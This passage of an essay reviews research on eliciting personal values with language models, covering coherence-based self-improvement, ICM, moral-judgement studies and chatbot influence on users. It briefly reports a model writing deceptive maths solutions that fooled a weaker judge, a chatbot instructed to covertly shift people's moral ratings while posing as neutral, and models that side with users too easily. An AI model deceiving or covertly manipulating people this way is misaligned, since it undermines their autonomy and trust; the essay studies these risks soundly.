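This failure is easy to fix when people know what they like, because one sentence about the sun would have revealed the task. Wen and colleagues suggest something similar for AI companies, with people writing the principles and ICM labeling which replies follow them. A few of the person's own choices might also be enough to guide the search. But both remedies require elicitation first. Someone has to tell the system what is unusual about Dana, and she may not know it herself until a question brings it out.

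### A formal definition of coherence

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. Take a list of questions and choose one answer to each. The coherence of these answers is

log₂ P(first answer) + log₂ P(second answer, given the first) + log₂ P(third answer, given the first two) + …

where a model, called the prior, supplies the probabilities. If the order of the questions makes no difference, the sum is the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together. With its sign reversed, it is also roughly the number of bits needed to write the answers down, so coherent answers are ones that a short description can capture.

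Their example is about sauces. Suppose the prior gives these probabilities:

| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Another sauce on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on fries | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Another sauce on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayonnaise is the least probable answer for each food considered separately, at 0.30 against 0.35 for either alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, with a coherence of log₂ 0.30, or −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. This example supports considering answers jointly, since choosing the best guess for each question separately misses the best pair.

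But suppose the table describes the customers of a restaurant. The most coherent pair is wrong for 70% of them. Asking a customer what she puts on burgers works much better. If she says mayonnaise, we also know what she puts on fries. If she says mustard, the two remaining options for her fries are equally likely, so we can't use coherence to choose between them.

ICM's measure, mutual predictability, is slightly different because it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Suppose one customer in a hundred puts chilli oil on both foods and nobody puts it on just one. Each answer guarantees the other, so ICM's measure gives this pair the highest possible score, the same as mayonnaise on both. Qiu and colleagues' measure gives it −6.6 because the first answer is so rare. Mutual support alone would leave the method open to the old complaint about circularity,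 which Qiu and colleagues mention when they compare the two measures.

### Equilibrium without a person

Qiu and colleagues describe reflective equilibrium as a possible end state of this optimisation. They follow later versions of the idea in which beliefs range from particular to general, so Dana's rule about candour and her choice about the story would both be answers to questions. They credit Beisbart and colleagues, among others, with earlier formal models, but object that these use very simple sets of beliefs and mostly involve no learning. A language model can assess answers written in ordinary prose without anyone listing the arguments that connect them.

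It also removes the need to set weights by hand, since the prior determines how strongly one answer supports another. But the links then depend on which views the model predicts people will hold together. If most people who want candour about their work also want it about their appearance, the model will count Dana's exception as a small incoherence, even if she has thought about it and sees no conflict.

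To find coherent answers, Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which picks a question at random, draws a new answer according to its probability given all the other answers, and repeats. They prove that this eventually visits sets of answers in proportion to their probability, or favours the most coherent sets more strongly if the designer chooses. The proof requires that the sampler can get from any set of answers to any other by changing one answer at a time. The sauce table fails this condition. Starting from mustard and ketchup, the sampler can never reach mayonnaise on both, because it would have to pass through a combination with zero probability. If each zero-probability combination had a probability of 0.001 instead, the sampler would take about 700 steps on average to get there. Changing one answer at a time could then find the best overall view, but it may take a long time, and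 Qiu and colleagues don't guarantee a fast search.

### What the theorems guarantee

One theorem says that coherence limits how misleading a small set of correct answers can be. Suppose a set of answers takes L bits to describe, and we know the right answers to N questions drawn at random. With 95% probability, the accuracy on those N questions differs from the accuracy on all the questions by at most

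√((2L + 5.8) / 2N)

If L is 100 and N is 1,000, the limit is 32 percentage points. If N is 100, the limit is 101 points, which guarantees nothing. Dana would have to answer hundreds of questions before the theorem gave her a useful guarantee. The theorem also assumes that each question has a fixed right answer.

The main theorem covers methods that penalise answers for needing a long description. It shows that one guaranteed minimum on their accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that produces the right answers. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the best available prior, because it has learned from the largest sample. They caution that the result concerns very unlucky cases, and that a method with the best guarantee may still do worse than others in typical ones. They have not compared their method with others in an experiment, and their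 explanation of why coherence works without explicit labels is a conjecture.

A pretrained model plausibly comes close to the process that produces right answers about facts. But the right answers about Dana's values come from Dana, and the model has mostly learned from other people. By the theorem's logic, the right prior for her would be a model of her, which is what elicitation is meant to build.

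The definition also assumes that the order in which the model receives examples doesn't matter. Qiu and colleagues accept that this is only approximately true of real language models, but their search doesn't require it to hold exactly.

### Maths problems and a single voice

Their experiments are mostly about truth. In one, a small model answered 100 school maths problems and repeatedly revised its answers in light of the others. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy was often higher partway through, and the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying those rounds required knowing the answers. On new problems, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

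In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest and deceptive solutions to hard maths problems, and a much weaker model judged them. It preferred the deceptive solutions when it rated each one separately, but the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how much more probable related solutions were together than separately. This is encouraging for finding errors, because a false step in one proof tends to clash with true steps in others, but it is less clear that an unusual preference would clash with anything.

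In the experiment closest to Dana's problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, then revised its answers for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they chose a set-up that showed the effect clearly, and that two others gave weaker results in the same direction. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding answers for predicting each other can make their styles more alike. Dana wants one tone for applications and another for stories, and a system that treats that difference as a lack of coherence may remove it.

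### Whose values does the coherence reflect?

When a search like this succeeds, the coherent answers might match what the model already believed, what most people think, or what a particular person values. These often coincide, so a good score doesn't show which one the search found. The tests differ mainly in where their right answers came from:

| Test | Source of the right answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
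| Maths problems and misconceptions | Facts | Close to training on reference answers |
| Comparisons between replies | Majority of four people | Better than single annotators' labels |
| Everyday moral judgements | Crowds of annotators | At least 81% |
| Poems about the sun | One imagined person's taste | No better than guessing |

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgements, using four pretrained models. On one collection of everyday judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, all four scored at least 81%. On ETHICS, another collection, the smallest Llama model improved from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality but only from 52% to 60% on comparing how pleasant two outcomes were. ETHICS excludes ambiguous cases and includes only those on which most annotators agreed. High scores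 therefore show that pretrained models can reproduce most people's judgements about fairly clear cases, which is useful, but Dana needs help with less clear ones.

Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM reduced signs of social bias. They asked models whether people from 213 groups have various human rights, and the error rate fell from 12.0% for pretrained models to 4.1% with ICM. This result is harder to interpret because the correct answer is always that the group has the right. A search that drifted towards giving every claim the same label, as ICM can, would also do well.

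There is direct evidence that a model can sort examples by a different distinction from the one it was asked to use. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used political statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When they asked for accuracy, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. They didn't test ICM, but they tested a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. If Dana asked such a system to sort replies by candour, it might sort them by length or politeness instead, and the labels would still be perfectly consistent.

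The same study mixed maths solutions with political opinions. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths, whereas a good method would be confident only about the maths. So a system that filled in Dana's missing views might not warn her when it had stopped predicting them and started guessing.

A related worry is that coherence could lead to a consistent but false worldview. Qiu and colleagues reply that the prior already contains a lot of knowledge, and that mistaken ideologies usually turn out to conflict with new observations. Their example is the conflict between the defence of slavery and the idea of universal human rights. But defenders of slavery could also restore consistency by denying that the enslaved had those rights, as many did, so which belief gets revised depends on the prior.

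### When a model suggests what you mean

The alternative is for the model to point out considerations and let the person decide. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* comes closest to testing this. In its first study, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple simulated orchard was behaving respectfully towards the others, and explained why. GPT-3.5 then suggested which features they seemed to be relying on and others they might consider. They replied and could revise their earlier judgements, which seven of them did. Afterwards, everyone labelled 50 new scenes.

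A model that had read the whole conversation predicted these labels with 68% accuracy, on a measure where guessing would get 50%. A version without the reflective dialogue got 59%. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, and the corresponding figures were 65% and 53%. Only one of the nine went back to revise. GPT-3.5 is very weak by current standards, so a newer model would probably predict people better.

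But reflection may have caused the improvement either by helping people explain what they already thought or by changing what they thought. If it changed their views, a model that had read the suggestions would be better at predicting their labels, since they labeled the scenes after the conversation. The interviews support both explanations. Some participants kept their original view, but the paper says that the system's suggestions "actively shaped" people's definitions of respect, and names five who reconsidered theirs after seeing the alternatives. The study didn't have participants label scenes beforehand, or ask them later whether they still endorsed their new definitions. The system also didn't look for contradictions and show them to people, which Dana would need.

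*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) showed people contradictions, though the statements were about everyday matters such as economics and psychology rather than their own values. In the first experiment, 62 people tried to explain nine inconsistencies, and all of them found explanations easily. They mostly changed or dropped a general rule instead of a particular fact, and they tended to revise more than they had to. If Dana were shown that her rule about never softening the truth conflicts with her choice about the story, she would probably change the rule too, and a program that looked for the smallest possible repair might predict her badly. There is also a risk that people who can explain any conflict can probably justify whichever resolution someone suggests.

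### Advice that works without reasons

Several studies suggest that people follow such suggestions. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people read advice from ChatGPT against sacrificing one life to save five, and it affected their judgements whether or not it came with an argument. If a verdict alone can change people's judgements, some of them are deferring to the model rather than weighing its reasons. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on similar dilemmas shifted people's judgements and they underestimated its influence, so asking Dana whether the assistant swayed her wouldn't be a reliable test.

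Dana also couldn't always tell from how the conversation felt whether the interviewer was steering her. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as a neutral ethics coach while subtly pushing people's ratings of an immoral event. It tried to lower ratings above the middle of the scale and raise ratings below it. It had five minutes and was told to use questions and comparisons, bring up things like motives and pressure, and never ask anyone to change their rating. An honest interviewer helping Dana reflect would use much the same methods.

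A model can also be too easily swayed by the user. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training models on moral arguments they had rated themselves made them decisive but easily swayed. It measures consistency partly by whether a model gives the same verdict when the options swap places, and validity partly by whether the model resists siding with the narrator of a post asking for advice. If Dana described her friend's criticism as cruel, a model that passed the first test but failed the second might accept her description and build a coherent set of values around it.

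Developers could measure a model's influence by randomising its suggestions. Suppose many users have the same conflict as Dana, between a rule and a choice about the story. The assistant could suggest that one group limit the rule, suggest that a second withdraw the choice, and show a third the conflict without suggesting anything. If 70% of the first group limit the rule but only 40% of the second do, which suggestion people saw decided the outcome for at least 30% of them. The third group would show what people do without a suggestion.
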